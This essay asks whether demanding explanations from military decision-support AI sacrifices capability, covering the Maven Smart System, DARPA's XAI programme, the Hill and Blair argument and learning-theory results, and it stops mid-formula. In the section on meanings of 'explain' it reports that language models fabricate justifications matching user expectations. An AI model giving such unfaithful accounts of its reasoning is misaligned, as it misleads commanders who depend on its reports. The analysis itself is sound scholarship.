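# Does explaining AI decisions to military commanders limit AI to what people can understand?

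## What a commander gets from an AI system and what counts as an explanation

Military decision support systems are programs that give a commander information, predictions or recommendations and leave the decision to the commander. Older systems apply rules that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones get their rules through machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large amount of data. These rules can be very hard for a person to follow. Many people therefore hold that a commander should act on a system's advice only if someone can explain the reasons for it. Critics answer that this requirement would limit military AI to what people can understand and sacrifice its best advice. Who is right depends a good deal on what kind of advice the system gives and on what "explain" means, because people use the word in at least four senses.

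### From sensor data to an order

Decision support systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme by the American colonel John Boyd to describe what these systems do. Boyd split decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

In the observing step, satellites, drones, radars and radio intercepts deliver far more material than analysts can review. Vision models mark vehicles, aircraft and soldiers in the images, and other models sort phone calls, broadcasts and social media posts. In the orienting step, the software combines these findings, so that a truck in a drone's video and a transmitter located by an antenna become one symbol on a map. In the deciding step, it can generate and rank candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can turn any of this into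 a written briefing. The commander then accepts, changes or rejects a plan, and the staff write the order.

The commander receives three kinds of output through this chain, and they differ in how anyone would find out that one is wrong.

A classification tells the commander what something is, for example that an object is a rocket launcher. That is either true or false now, and a second drone flight may show which. Developers can also measure how often a model errs on images whose content they know, but the result holds only for similar conditions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston might not work over Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

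A prediction is a claim about what will happen, such as that a unit will move north by tomorrow. It can be checked only afterwards, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether "70 per cent" was the right figure. Testing that figure requires many similar forecasts. Weather services have them, along with well-understood physics, and still forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Probasco and colleagues point out that for uprisings there are at most a few hundred past cases. Some uncertainty also remains however much data there is. Someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times knows that it lands heads half the time but still can't predict the next toss.

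A recommended course of action, such as striking a bridge tonight, rests on classifications and predictions, plus a judgment about what is worth achieving and how much to sacrifice for it. Recommendations are the hardest of the three to check because nobody can see how the rejected plans would have turned out.

These distinctions are less clear in real products. Lavender, an Israeli military system known mainly through journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, uses phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address to compute a risk score for each person. The score looks like a classification, but it works as a recommendation once the software ranks people by it and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Wood and colleagues note that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake, and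 that the mistake is more serious in the second because of what people do with the output.

### The Maven Smart System

The American system that has drawn the most attention is the Maven Smart System. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts that it began as Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, where an object of interest might appear for only a moment. Google, the first contractor, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. The software company Palantir now supplies the platform.

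Maven combines satellite images, other sensor data, intelligence on enemy troops and information on where forces are in one interface. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), users identify targets there, compare possible responses and track the results. A Pentagon official demonstrated how Maven turns a detected threat into a targeting workflow by comparing the available forces and weapons and giving a commander options. The detection is a classification, and the options are courses of action. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes a further expansion into modelling and simulation, which would add predictions.

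Language models let users question Maven in ordinary language. Analysts have also passed material from the platform to language models for tasks such as picking out possible targets, former officials and contractors told the BBC (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline). Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A general may therefore read a brief that one model helped write about objects that another model detected.

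The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used the language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, cautions in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the number of strikes need not be due to Maven. Maven's role in a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab is disputed.

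The system has since spread. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had over 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January, and that a March memo directed the department to make Maven a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year. *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (Calea Europeană, 2026) reports that NATO also uses it and that Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November.

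Meanwhile, the underlying language models have changed. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and said in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar also said that the switch did not disrupt operations, though he is a supplier talking about his own product. But Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the months the removal took showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

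### Four meanings of "explain"

Suppose that an enemy brigade stands east of a river and that a decision support system recommends striking a road bridge tonight. The case is invented, and so are the numbers. The system has ranked three possible strikes by the delay each would cause on average:

| Strike | Chance that the brigade depends on the site | Delay if it does | Expected delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
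| Road bridge | 70% | 30 hours | 21 hours |
| Fuel depot | 50% | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Crossroads | 90% | 10 hours | 9 hours |

The commander asks for an explanation. Four quite different answers would count as one.

**A model whose workings a person can follow** might only multiply the second column by the third, in which case the table is the whole explanation. An officer can check it and dispute it. If a scout reports that the brigade is preparing to ford the river further south, the officer can see that the bridge still ranks first only if the chance that it will be needed is above 40 per cent, because 40 per cent of 30 hours is 12 hours, the figure for the depot. The officer can also see that the table leaves out an assumption, which is that the vehicles in the drone images belong to the brigade. If they do not, all three strikes are equally pointless, and the ranking will not show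 it.

A model here is a rule that turns inputs into an output. A learning method picks its model from a set of candidates called the model class. One example of a model class is the set of all decision trees with at most ten leaves. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a leaf is one of the answers at which the series can end. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. An opaque model, often called a black box, is one that a person cannot follow even with full access to its code and numbers. The usual example is a large neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic with millions or billions of learned numbers. Interpretability is a matter of degree. In a balanced decision tree with 10,000 leaves, an officer could trace any single answer through about fourteen questions, but nobody could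 keep the whole tree in mind.

A **post hoc explanation** describes a model from outside, using a separate method after the model has produced its output. If a neural network with thousands of inputs produces the ranking, engineers can run a second program that hides one input at a time and records how far the bridge's score drops. The score might halve without the vehicle detections and barely move without the river level. The commander then gets a list of the inputs that mattered most. An explanation is called faithful if it states what actually produced the output, and a post hoc explanation may or may not be faithful. If two inputs carry the same information, for example, hiding either one barely changes the score, so both look unimportant even though the network relies on them.

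A staff officer might justify the strike on its merits by saying that the bridge is the only crossing within 40 kilometres that can carry tanks, that friendly reserves need 24 hours to arrive, and that a curfew keeps civilians off the road after ten. Anyone with a map and the reserves' timetable can test these claims without knowing anything about the network. The claims may be sound even if the network ranked the bridge first for a poor reason, such as that commanders in its training data usually struck bridges. An explanation can also describe the network accurately and show that its reason was bad.

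A justification can also address whether a day's delay is worth having, which the ranking leaves out. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, makes the same complaint about real systems. He says that armies use them mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory.

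This kind of explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one when it comes from a language model. If a commander asks why it recommends the bridge, the model will produce fluent reasons that read like an account of how it reached the recommendation. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models fabricate justifications, and that these tend to match what the user expects rather than the process behind the output.

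**Information about sources and past reliability.** The commander might instead learn that the vehicle detections come from a drone flight at 14:10, that the bridge's load limit comes from a 2019 survey, and that in 200 exercises where the system gave a 70 per cent chance of a crossing, the unit crossed 142 times. None of the 200 took place with the river in flood. This information helps the commander judge how far to trust the figure tonight, particularly if it has been raining, but it gives no reason for striking the bridge.

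Probasco and colleagues show how much the wording matters. A system could display a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The second wording prompts the reader to ask whether the current case resembles the past ones. But such records go out of date. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, whatever its analysts had learned about Claude's typical mistakes did not automatically apply to the successors.

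Only a demand for an interpretable model limits which kinds of model a developer can choose. Even with an opaque model, a commander can get a post hoc explanation, a record of past reliability and, if someone can produce one, a justification.

### Three sources of opacity

An officer may fail to understand a system for reasons that have little to do with how capable it is. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, takes from computer science three reasons systems are hard to understand: intentional concealment, technological illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. He expects all three to affect military systems.

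Concealment means secrecy, as when armed forces classify how their targeting software works. The officer at the bridge may also lack the clearance to see the radio intercepts behind the 70 per cent. Granting that clearance would solve the problem. Illiteracy here means that the officer has all the documents but lacks the technical knowledge to understand them. Training helps, and so does having an expert to consult. Probasco and colleagues propose formal qualifications for the people who operate such systems and an AI safety officer in each unit.

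Cognitive mismatch remains after both of these are gone. Even the engineers who built the network, with access to every file, cannot explain in terms a person could follow why the bridge came first. The Lieber Institute article gives two reasons. First, a single output can involve millions of operations, which nobody can trace in full. Second, a network processes information so differently from people that even a complete trace would make no sense to the reader. The first reason follows from the number of operations, but the second is a much stronger claim, which Sullivan takes from another scholar and does not test.

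Of the three obstacles, only mismatch bears directly on whether explanation limits what military AI can do. With secrecy or ignorance, somebody understands the model or could learn to, so the commander can get an explanation without any change to the system or its advice. With mismatch, nobody can understand the model, so if the commander insists on workings that a human can follow, the developer has to build a different one, which may put the fuel depot first.

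## The argument that explanation limits capability

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, invited proposals for its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA planned the programme on the assumption that the models people understand best are usually not the ones that perform best. Critics of explanation requirements now make a similar claim about the plans that commanders understand best.

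### DARPA's programme and its chart

DARPA attributed the difficulty of explaining AI decisions to AI's own success. Early systems reasoned in logical steps over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a record of the steps could serve as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and failed in messy real conditions. Machine learning worked better, but its models were harder to read. DARPA's programme announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate.

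DARPA aimed to give developers more options along this line and to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. The intended users were people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes such a user as an expert in the subject but not in machine learning, which is also true of most commanders.

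The programme had three strategies:

- **Deep explanation** keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that parts of it correspond to things a person can name. Alternatively, developers train a second network to put reasons into words. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of a system that labels a photograph as a downy woodpecker and mentions the red spot on the bird's crown.
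- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something more readable, such as a short list of if-then rules. DARPA wanted this work done even if the resulting models performed less well.
- **Model induction** treats any model as a black box, observes which outputs follow from which inputs, and fits a simpler model to the results. This is a post hoc explanation. DARPA also suggested using story generation to produce plausible accounts of a system's reasoning, though a plausible account need not be faithful.

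Of the three, only interpretable models restrict the model class.

David Gunning, the programme manager, charted the trade-off for prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The vertical axis shows accuracy and the horizontal axis shows explainability. Deep learning is at the top left, decision trees are at the bottom right, and other methods lie in between.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. Rudin asked which algorithms could have produced it, since comparing a decision tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair. The chart also implies a single test on a fixed dataset, whereas analysts normally examine their results, find faults in the data and try again. A readable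 model makes those faults easier to find. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, based mainly on work in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance.

DARPA never presented the chart as a measurement. Gunning's 2016 slides mark explainability as "notional", and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, also calls the graph notional. This answers only part of Rudin's objection, because the announcement stated the tension itself as a fact. By 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension.

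When the programme ended in 2021, DARPA was still showing the chart and labelling it notional. But in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek also presents a result that does not fit a strict trade-off. Researchers at Berkeley used algorithms meant for explaining an image classifier to check whether it was using the right parts of a picture, which let them correct some of its first guesses. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft. This shows that work on explanation can sometimes improve accuracy, but not that interpretable models can match neural networks, since the classifier was still a neural network.

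DARPA's teams worked on classifying events in video and other media and on controlling simulated autonomous systems. This work does not show, without further argument, that commanders lose good plans by asking for reasons.

### Hill and Blair's three principles

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that explanation limits AI's capability. Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at US Army Cyber Command. They expect advanced AI to recommend strategies that look wrong to experienced officers but work, and they give three principles to explain why such recommendations will be hard to handle.

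**Strategic acuity** is their term for judgment that is far more creative and effective than a person's, at least in some complex domains. They expect it partly because learning systems can find faint patterns in more data than any staff could read, such as the records of millions of wargames. Some systems also learn by playing against themselves, without human examples, so they don't pick up human habits. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned this way and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go within hours.

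Those games, however, have fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can play millions of them and learn from each one, whereas nobody can replay a war. The philosopher Thomas Simpson, who makes a similar case to Hill and Blair's, accepts part of this difficulty. He points out in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that the real enemy does not take part in training and changes its methods once the fighting starts.

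**The inverse relation between creativity and comprehensibility** means that the more original a recommendation is, the harder it is for commanders to understand at once. Hill and Blair's examples include a move in Go that experts took for a mistake and General Grant's march on Vicksburg in 1863, which his subordinate Sherman thought reckless. Part of the principle is true by definition, since a plan is not obvious if people can't immediately see the point of it. It matters more to a commander whether the plan is still obscure after an hour's explanation, which the principle doesn't address. Surprise is also not a sign of quality, since a foolish plan can puzzle a staff as much as a brilliant one.

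No explanation can fully convey a system's reasons to a commander who has to decide in real time. The system's calculations may not correspond to anything in human reasoning. It can still offer an explanation, but Hill and Blair compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents, which satisfies the child but has nothing to do with what happened. Such an explanation is very hard to check, and in wartime there is little time to try. Questioning the system also delays decisions. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders took longer to decide because they questioned a system's logic.

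Hill and Blair show that full explanations are probably out of reach for the most advanced systems, but a commander may be able to manage with a partial one, such as the staff officer's case for striking the bridge.

Hill and Blair conclude that commanders will have to choose between acting on advice they don't understand and rejecting it, which risks losing to an enemy who uses AI. Hill and Blair would therefore base trust in a system on checks of its outputs instead of on explanations.

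### The argument in four premises

The case against requiring explanations can be put as four premises, which together make up what may be called the constraint argument:

1. On some military decisions, the best recommendations come from systems that people cannot follow.
2. No commander can follow a faithful explanation of such a recommendation in the time available.
3. Commanders may act only on recommendations for which they have a faithful explanation that they can follow.
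4. Without that rule, commanders would act on the better recommendations and get better results.

The conclusion is that the rule limits military AI to what people can follow and makes results worse. In their essay, Hill and Blair state something close to premises 1 and 2, oppose the kind of rule described in premise 3, and leave premise 4 mostly implicit.

The example of the invented brigade east of the river illustrates why the conclusion follows. The best strike in the officer's table was the bridge, with an expected delay of 21 hours. Suppose an opaque network recommends a railway yard that nobody had considered, and striking it would in fact delay the brigade by 27 hours on average. Nobody can explain the choice by tonight, so the rule forbids the strike and the commander hits the bridge. Without the rule, the commander would have hit the yard and delayed the brigade by six more hours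 on average.

The conclusion does not follow if any premise is false. If premise 1 is false, a readable table does as well as any network, and the rule does not reduce performance. This is close to Rudin's position. If premise 2 is false, the staff get their explanation before the aircraft take off, and the commander can strike the yard with the rule in force. Premise 2 is much more plausible when time is short. A ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile has no time for any explanation, but staffs plan some operations over weeks.

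Premise 3 is a claim about what armed forces require. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) reports that numerous bodies, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, have argued against unexplainable AI in autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. But these opinions about what weapons should contain do not yet amount to a rule about which recommendations a commander may act on.

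The rule in premise 3 is also unusually strict because it demands a faithful explanation. An army might instead accept evidence that the recommendation is sound. If a staff officer can show from a photograph that the yard holds the brigade's only bridging equipment, that may be reason enough to strike it, however the network reached its recommendation. Under this looser rule, the commander could act on the recommendation even if premises 1 and 2 were true.

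Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1, although it seems to and is therefore easy to overlook. The commander can't tell which of the unexplained recommendations are good. Simpson concedes this. A surprising plan is by definition one that people judge riskier than their own, and nobody can know beforehand whether they are right, so the commander can rely only on the system's general record.

Suppose that the network makes an unexplained recommendation on ten such nights. Seven times its choice beats striking the bridge by 6 hours, and three times it falls short by 20. A commander who always follows the network gains 42 hours and loses 60, ending up 18 hours worse off than one who always strikes the bridge. Premise 1 is still true, because the network had the best recommendation on seven nights. But premise 4 is false, and the rule does more good than harm. If *p* is the share of nights on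 which the network is right, following it is better than always striking the bridge only when 6*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 77 per cent.

An explanation might also help a commander pick out the three bad nights. One lesson Turek lists from DARPA's user studies, which had about 12,700 participants, is that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. This finding is only suggestive, because probably few of the participants were in anything like a commander's position. Premise 4 can also fail if commanders who are free to act on unexplained advice ignore it.

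But if a system's record is good enough, Simpson thinks commanders have a duty to follow its recommendations. One objection is that patients may refuse a treatment because they want to know the basis for it, even if refusing lowers their chance of recovery. Simpson replies that patients may do this because the risk is their own, but commanders are not free to accept a greater risk to their soldiers for the sake of an explanation. The duty applies only if the armed force knows that the system's recommendations lead to better results. Without an explanation, it has to learn this from testing and past performance.

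### A rule about models or a rule about recommendations

An armed force could apply premise 3 by building and buying only interpretable models, or by using whatever model works best and discarding any recommendation that nobody can explain.

A rule that models must be interpretable affects every output, including the routine ones. The army would have to give up a neural network that finds vehicles in drone images, even though an analyst can check each vehicle by looking at the picture. The performance lost is the difference between the best interpretable model and the best model of any kind, which researchers can estimate by running both on the same data. DARPA's chart, which plots methods as points, would have shown this loss if anyone had put real numbers on it.

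A rule about recommendations lets the army keep the network. If the network recommends the bridge and the staff can explain why, the strike goes ahead. The commander loses only proposals the staff can't explain, like the railway yard. To calculate the net loss, one would need to know how often the discarded proposals were better than what the commander did instead, and by how much, then subtract the harm the rule prevented by stopping the bad ones. A comparison of average accuracy does not provide these figures.

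Hill and Blair worry mainly about discarded recommendations. Their typical case is a brilliant plan from a system already in use, and such plans could matter a great deal even if they are rare. Simpson expects that decision support systems will sometimes confirm or slightly improve on what a commander would have done, but that the biggest advantage will come from surprising plans. If so, a rule that discarded one recommendation in fifty might eliminate most of the system's value. But Simpson's expectation is a forecast, and small improvements to thousands of routine decisions could also add up to a lot.

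The two versions of the rule need different evidence. Much of Rudin's evidence concerns predictions from well-organised data, such as whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. If it carries over to military data, banning opaque models for similar tasks would sacrifice little capability. It is much less useful for judging a system that searches through possible plans and finds one no officer had thought of.

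### An adversary without the rule

Losing six hours of delay may matter more if the enemy has no such rule. This competitive version of the constraint argument is half of Hill and Blair's dilemma. Simpson makes a similar point by quoting the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who expects the most successful militaries to be those that "effectively understand and employ" AI's alien forms of cognition. Scharre's prediction isn't quite an argument for acting without understanding, since it includes understanding the AI.

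American policy shows the same concern about falling behind. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, gave its January strategy memo the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling commanders that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave entirely as its users intend. But Hegseth was writing about the pace of adoption, not about explanations.

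The competitive version needs an assumption beyond the four premises, which is that the adversary acts on recommendations its commanders can't understand and does better as a result. It still fails if one of the original premises is false. If interpretable models are just as good, the adversary gets no better advice from opaque ones. If unexplained advice does more harm than good, the side that requires explanations has the advantage. Speed is a partial exception, because an adversary that skips the explanation can act sooner and may benefit even if its system's advice is no better. That argument doesn't need premise 1, as long as explanations take long enough to matter.

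American writers who make this argument often have China in mind. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, surveillance and targeting. China evidently wants these systems, but that doesn't show whether its commanders would act on advice they couldn't understand.

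Some signs suggest that they might hesitate. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, concentrating on 59 that discussed obstacles to it. Many of the experts were wary of using AI that was not trustworthy enough. They worried that it could start or escalate wars, kill civilians, attack their own forces or fight less effectively. These are the views of individual authors, and Bresnick makes no claim about their influence on the Chinese military.

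Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that a group of Chinese researchers in Xi'an is also developing an air combat system that can explain its decisions to people. This suggests that at least some Chinese developers consider explanations worth having, though it does not mean that Chinese officers have to wait for one before they act. The adversary may therefore be less indifferent to explanations than the competitive version of the argument assumes.

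## What a limit to interpretable models costs in theory

Premise 1 is that on some military decisions the best recommendations come from systems people cannot follow. One reading is that for some tasks no interpretable model is as accurate as the best opaque one, so an army that buys only interpretable models does worse at those tasks. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule learned from past examples works on new cases, supports part of this. The best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model of any kind. But developers have only limited data for finding a model, and the interpretable model they find is sometimes more accurate than the opaque one.

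### Learning from a smaller set

There is no generally accepted definition of an interpretable model. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) avoids this problem by studying what happens when interpretability is required, however it is defined. The paper calls the full class of models H and the subset that someone judges interpretable H_I. The standard could be a cap on the depth of a decision tree, or a panel's judgment of whether the parts of an image a network relied on make sense. The main condition is that these judgments do not depend on the training examples.

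The risk of a model h is the probability that it gets a new case wrong:

R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y)

Here x is the input, such as a drone image, and y is the correct answer, such as "rocket launcher". If R_min(H) is the lowest risk of any model in H, then

R_min(H) ≤ R_min(H_I)

because every model in H_I is also in H. For the same reason, the tallest soldier in a company cannot be taller than the tallest in the whole battalion. The two can be equally tall, though, and nothing in the inequality says how big the difference is. Rudin's view that the trade-off is a myth amounts to saying that for many problems it is close to zero.

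In practice nobody knows which model is best. A developer has a limited number of examples and typically picks the model with the fewest errors on them, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The risk of the model that comes out has two parts:

risk of the learned model = R_min(H) + [risk of the learned model − R_min(H)]

The first part is the approximation error, the risk that would remain even if the developer found the best model in the set. The second is the estimation error, the extra risk from picking a worse one. When the developer has to choose from H_I, the same formula applies with H_I in place of H. The approximation error then cannot fall, but the estimation error may.

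### How limited data can favour the interpretable model

Estimation error comes from choosing a rule that fits the examples by luck. Suppose a developer has records of ten past crises, some of which led to an uprising, and tests 1,000 rules that predict by tossing a coin. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one will. The developer will pick that rule, but it will do no better than chance in the eleventh crisis. With only ten such rules to test, the chance that any of them gets all ten crises right is about 1 in 100.

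The general argument uses the gap between a model's error rate on the training examples and its true risk. The gap can make the chosen model look better than it is and the best model look worse. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest gap for any model in the set. Dziugaite and colleagues combine this with a standard result. Leaving out constants and a term for the desired level of confidence, the largest gap is at most about

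√(d/m)

where m is the number of examples and d is the set's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible its models are. Precisely, d is the size of the largest group of cases that the models can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a map can divide three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is three. H_I never has a higher VC dimension than H.

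The interpretable model is more accurate if restricting the choice to H_I lowers estimation error more than it raises approximation error. When the number of training examples is far larger than d, estimation error is small for both sets and only approximation error matters. The army then loses accuracy by requiring an interpretable model, unless H_I contains one about as good as the best in H, and collecting more data won't recover that loss. With less data, the lower estimation error of H_I may match or outweigh its higher approximation error.

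These invented numbers show how the result can flip:

| | Opaque model, from H | Interpretable model, from H_I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximation error | 5% | 8% |
| Estimation error with little data | 9 points | 2 points |
| **Total risk with little data** | **14%** | **10%** |
| Estimation error with much data | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| **Total risk with much data** | **6%** | **8.2%** |

If estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as in the formula, cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. The two models have the same risk, 8.9 per cent, when the dataset is about 5.4 times the size of the small one. The interpretable model may therefore be the better choice for a developer with a small dataset but stop being so after several years of collecting data.

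One of the cases in the paper favours opaque models. If H contains a model that makes almost no mistakes, H's gap can shrink in proportion to d/m instead of √(d/m). With 10,000 examples, and d equal to 100 for H and 25 for H_I, the usual formula gives H_I a gap of 5 per cent and the faster rate gives H a gap of 1 per cent, again ignoring constants. So if H_I contains no nearly perfect model, the larger set may have lower estimation error as well as lower approximation error.

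### Forecasts, sensor images and plans

Forecasts of rare wartime events, such as uprisings, seem to be a case where data is scarce. There may be only a handful of past cases of a particular enemy deciding to cross a particular kind of river. A developer who fits a flexible model to so few cases runs a high risk of finding a pattern that arose by chance.

Sensor imagery looks like the opposite case. Pictures are plentiful, and a picture of a tank nearly always contains enough information to recognise the tank, so very low error rates are possible. Both the amount of data and the faster rate favour the large set. But these advantages depend on having labelled images of the object in question. An army may own millions of pictures of trucks but only thirty of a new missile launcher, so the launcher is again a case with little data.

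The theory also assumes that training examples and new cases come from the same source. This is often false in war, because an enemy who learns that a system looks for vehicles in columns will stop driving in columns. A simple model does not necessarily work better than a complicated one after such a change, since a short rule about columns would fail completely. But it is easier to see why a simple model failed and to replace it.

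The theory barely applies to recommended courses of action, because it needs a correct answer y for each past case and rejected plans have none. A computer wargame can supply outcomes for any number of plans, which would put a planning system in the much-data case. But running more games then lowers the system's risk of error about the wargame, which may be quite different from its risk of error about a real war.

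### Large networks often need less data than the bounds suggest

The formula with d and m gives a ceiling on estimation error, but for large neural networks that ceiling is often far above the actual error. A network with millions of adjustable numbers can fit its training examples perfectly, including their random quirks, so the classical view predicts that it will do badly on new cases. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), a well-known account of this discrepancy, found that error on new cases falls twice. As models grow more flexible, the error first falls and then rises, as the textbooks say. Once they can fit every training example exactly, making them larger lowers the error again.

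*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) attributes such results to "soft inductive biases". A developer can keep an enormous set of possible models as long as the learning method is biased toward some solutions over others. Mathematicians can then prove useful limits on the error of models with billions of adjustable numbers. In these proofs, the size of the set matters much less than how strongly the method is biased toward the solution it finds.

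This weakens the case for interpretable models when data are scarce. In the invented example, the interpretable model had a risk of 10 per cent with little data. The opaque model has a higher risk only if its estimation error is above 5 percentage points, and a well-designed network might stay below that.

Developers can also supply the preference by training a network on other data first. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a network trained on large numbers of artificial tables, which can make predictions on a new table of up to about 50,000 rows without further training. The network outperforms carefully tuned tree-based models, but these are also opaque because they combine many trees. Still, the result shows that an opaque model may need few examples of the task at hand, although *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that the performance of such models depends heavily on how many examples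 they get.

An army with 200 records of past crises therefore can't assume that a short list of rules will beat a pretrained network. It would have to test both on crises that weren't used to develop either one, and with so few records the test would be imprecise.

### When many models fit equally well

So far the 3-point difference in approximation error has been an assumption. A second line of theory gives reasons to expect the difference to be small for many problems. It builds on the observation that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes.

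Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose error on the training data is within a chosen tolerance θ of the lowest error in that class. If the best model gets 20 per cent of the examples wrong and θ is 1 percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of 21 per cent or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set. They argue that if the set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

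A simplified version of the theory assumes that the simple models are a random sample of the whole class. Suppose that a class has 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are good and 526 are simple. The chance that all 526 simple models are bad is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or half a per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the models are good, the class needs 5,156 simple models to make that chance similarly small. The paper acknowledges that no real class of simple models is a random sample, so it also gives a version without that assumption.

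Villages on a map illustrate this version of the theorem. If no point in a country is more than 10 kilometres from a village, then any region that contains a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres has a village in it. A region that contains four such circles without overlap has at least four villages. The country stands for the complex class, the villages for the simple models and the region for the Rashomon set.

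The argument needs two assumptions. The simple models must be spread throughout the complex class, because if they are clustered in one part of it, none of them may be among the models that perform nearly as well as the best one. The measure of error must also be smooth, so that models close together have similar errors. Even then, the result concerns errors on the training data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the set of models that would perform nearly as well as the best one on new cases, because that depends on data nobody has.

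The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. Trees with ten leaves are not spread throughout the set of all neural networks, and the closer the nearest tree must be, the larger the trees have to be. In the lottery version, "simpler" means only that a model comes from a smaller set, so a Rashomon set could be full of simpler models that no officer could follow.

The right tolerance also depends on the use. One percentage point of extra error may be trivial for a bank predicting which loans will go unpaid, but it means 1,000 more mistakes for an army classifying 100,000 vehicles.

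### Why noise makes simple models more competitive

Rashomon sets tend to be large when the data are noisy, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine the answer. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the connection in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable from one sample to the next.
2. This widens the gap between performance on training data and on new data.
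3. A careful analyst notices the gap in tests on held-out data and switches to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so there is a better chance of finding an even simpler one among them.

Randomness in outcomes makes it harder to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time on clean data will be wrong 23 per cent of the time if chance reverses a fifth of the outcomes. On 100 examples, its measured error rate will then typically be about 4 percentage points away from the true rate, compared with about 2 with clean data.

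Noise of this kind also shrinks the real difference between models. If chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, a model with risk R on clean data has a risk of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R

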